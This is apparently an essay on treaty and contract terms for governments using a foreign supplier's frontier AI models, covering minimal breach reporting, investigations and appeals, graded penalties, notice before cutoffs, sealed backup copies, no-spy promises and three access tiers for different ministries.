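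The annex could set a time limit on urgent updates to safety classifiers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets the head of its technical body make certain urgent changes at once, but they lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council approves them.

A treaty binds states, so each supplier would also need a contract with matching terms. Chavez wants companies to commit to customer-held encryption keys, confidential computing, access logs, continuity plans and a way for customers to move their work elsewhere. Most companies already sell these features, but a binding commitment would stop them from withdrawing the features at will.

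The annex also has to define exactly what the supplier may learn. Each month, the recipient's own cleared reviewers, whom the supplier has approved, could report either "no serious breach found" or "serious breach found". They would send a report even when nothing had happened, so that its arrival revealed nothing. Each report would carry one bit of information, or 12 bits a year. By contrast, the hypothetical government's 1,009 daily alerts, each with one of 32 labels, could carry about 5,000 bits a day, enough to smuggle out a good deal of text.

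A monthly message is too slow if somebody is using the model to attack a power grid, so reviewers should have to report a confirmed breach of that kind immediately. The supplier would learn something about its timing, but only after the reviewers had confirmed a serious violation.

### Investigation, appeal and penalties

American law on exported arms is the nearest precedent for checking how a foreign government uses what it has bought. It requires US agencies to monitor exports so as to give "reasonable assurance" that buyers use them for the agreed purposes, a standard that resembles the supplier's test. In practice, US officials mostly check whether the equipment is still there and properly guarded. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that the Defense Department had not evaluated whether its monitoring programme gave reasonable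 assurance about how buyers used the equipment. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if it required inspectors to count accounts and check servers but not to examine how the foreign government used the model.

For serious accusations, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a challenge inspection "for the sole purpose of clarifying and resolving any questions concerning possible non-compliance". The convention's council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accusation seriously damages diplomatic relations and might prompt a counter-accusation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require access within 24 hours, but only after every council member agreed, so the United States or China could block an inspection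 of itself.

For AI queries, a supplier with specific evidence should be able to start an investigation by the cleared reviewers and foreign specialists without the recipient's consent. If the ministry refused to produce queries that matched the stored hashes, the treaty could treat the refusal as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a lack of cooperation as a procedural violation, even without proof of what the party was hiding. The ministry then couldn't avoid a breach by withholding queries, although a government with an innocent but very sensitive secret might accept the penalty rather than show the text even to its own reviewers.

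The recipient should be able to appeal to a panel of three, with one member from each side and a neutral chair. The panel would examine the reviewers' procedure and written answers, not the queries. Service would continue during an appeal unless the chair found an immediate danger to life.

Penalties should rise in steps:

1. The recipient explains the breach and corrects it.
2. The supplier closes the accounts of the people or laboratory responsible.
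3. The ministry loses the relevant capability, such as advanced biology or cyber tools.
4. The supplier suspends the ministry.
5. The supplier suspends every covered body except essential public services.

The Reagan administration imposed a limited penalty of this kind in 1982, when it suspended shipments of cluster munitions to Israel over concerns about their use in Lebanon while the rest of the arms trade continued. A supplier is more likely to apply a penalty that does not end the whole relationship, and a limited penalty also spares an honest ministry from losing its service because of another ministry's conduct.

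### Notice and continuity before a cutoff

Access can end even when nobody has broken the rules, as it did in June 2026. Under Chavez's proposal, Washington could cut off an ally or trusted partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or using the model for a prohibited military purpose. The government would normally name its legal authority, give notice and let the partner fix the problem. It would try slower service or a supervised handover before a full cutoff, and systems for essential services such as health care would keep running even during a full cutoff. A narrowly defined emergency could justify faster action.

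He adds a separate rule for restrictions on a whole model, like the June order. The government would have to justify their breadth and choose the narrowest restriction that addressed its concern. Under that rule, the Commerce Department might have limited Fable 5's ability to find software flaws without barring every foreigner from the model. Current export rules allow the department to revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

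The nuclear trade shows why the supplier state's domestic law matters here. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. A stricter US law in 1978 led it to stop, and France took over the supply. The 2008 agreement between the United States and India requires a year's notice of termination. It also requires them to consider the "uninterrupted operation" of reactors before either demands the return of nuclear material.

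A year's notice would be valuable for AI too, but a promise of notice is of little use if the supplier can switch off the model on the day of the dispute. The treaty could require a sealed copy of the model in a third country, with a neutral body empowered to keep it running for 12 months. The copy would need security updates but not new features. Suppliers would worry about theft, and the supplier state might object that it could not stop a dangerous use quickly. Limiting the copy to health, tax and similar services would reduce the risk of dangerous use.

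The rules must also be public. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, warns that a few actors increasingly decide who may use advanced models, on terms that outsiders cannot see. In October 2026, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, and that it was unclear whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The clause should bar the supplier state from enforcing any access rule against the recipient before disclosing it.

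### Would the supplier state keep its promise?

Even the clearest promise not to collect queries is hard to verify. A recipient could inspect the supplier's servers and still miss a tap elsewhere, and a secret FISA order would forbid the company from disclosing it. Sealed hardware would help more than a legal promise alone. The United States has paired a promise with a hardware change before. It stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 and decided in 2007 to build future satellites without that capability. Chavez cites this as a precedent but notes that Europe kept building Galileo, its own navigation system.

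An executive promise is also easy to revoke. Chavez notes that the laws allowing cutoffs and data demands remain in force, while any president can cancel a policy against using them. He would start with the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected sales abroad, and write successful terms into law later. Until then, he argues, a public promise like the "ironclad" assurance of chip supplies to the United Arab Emirates would at least make a reversal harder. This might deter a cutoff that everyone could see, but it would have much less effect on secret collection, which might go undiscovered for years.

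The strongest reason for doubt is that states rarely agree to stop spying on each other. Germany sought such an agreement after the revelation that American intelligence had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, but did not get one. President Obama said in 2014 that there was "no country where we have a no-spy agreement".

Governments have sometimes accepted narrower limits. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their companies, although Washington later accused China of breaking the agreement. In 2013 the CIA's director ordered the agency to stop using vaccination programmes in its operations, after it had used a fake vaccination campaign in the search for Osama bin Laden. The White House made the policy public the next year because the episode had damaged trust in vaccination.

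A promise about AI queries could follow this example. The United States could still recruit officials and tap other channels, but it would not use its own AI companies to spy on a partner's ministries. American agencies would lose a convenient source of intelligence, but American companies could sell to governments that might otherwise buy elsewhere. This would be far easier to agree on than a general ban on espionage, though an agency might still make an exception for a partner it suspected of building a biological weapon.

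### Separate tiers for the health and defence ministries

A single set of terms would either expose too much of a defence ministry's work or leave a laboratory with too little oversight. The clause could instead create three tiers based on the work:

| | Public services | Sensitive research and network defence | Weapons planning and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Hospital administration, tax, army payroll | Vaccine research, searching state networks for flaws | Missile design, military operations, analysis of foreign officials |
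| Model | Hosted and sealed, with advanced biology and cyber tools off | Hosted and sealed, with those tools on for approved teams | The state's own computers |
| Who sees alerts | The ministry's security staff | Cleared national reviewers | The state itself |
| What the supplier learns | Which body has access | Which teams have access, and the monthly result | Nothing |
| Protection from cutoff | A year's notice and a sealed backup | Notice and appeal, except in emergencies | None needed for a copy the state already has |

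The scientist who asks how a virus might escape the current vaccine would work in the middle tier. If her query set off the classifier, a cleared virologist could read it, check it against the laboratory's declared vaccine work and dismiss the alert. The supplier would learn only that no serious breach had occurred that month. If the virologist found that the laboratory was building a weapon, the supplier could close the laboratory's accounts without cutting off hospitals.

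The defence ministry's vaccine laboratory would belong in the same tier, because its work and risks are the same. The ministry's payroll office would use the first tier. A mistaken suspicion about the soldiers' vaccine would then not halt work on the public one. The tiers also give the supplier a clearer rule to enforce. If a first-tier account is used to get detailed help with engineering a virus, that use is outside the account's permitted work, whichever ministry owns it.

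Network defence is the hardest case for the middle tier, because the US government wants to choose who gets the best tools for finding flaws. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described this power as a concern at the alliance's July meeting in Ankara. A supplier state might agree to seal a health laboratory's queries but insist on more information about a security agency's work. The agency could offer to run the model only against copies of its own networks, inside a system with no outside connection, so that it could find flaws but not use the model to attack anyone directly.

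The third tier keeps the most secret work out of the treaty. India's nuclear agreement with the United States similarly placed inspectors at declared civilian reactors but not at military ones. Critics objected that imported fuel for civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons, and AI access could likewise free engineers and computers for military projects. The defence ministry would also have to use a weaker, open-weight model. But Abecassis and colleagues argue that defence planning should not depend on a system whose owner can withdraw legal access, so a cautious ministry might choose its own computers even if the treaty offered it access to the supplier's.
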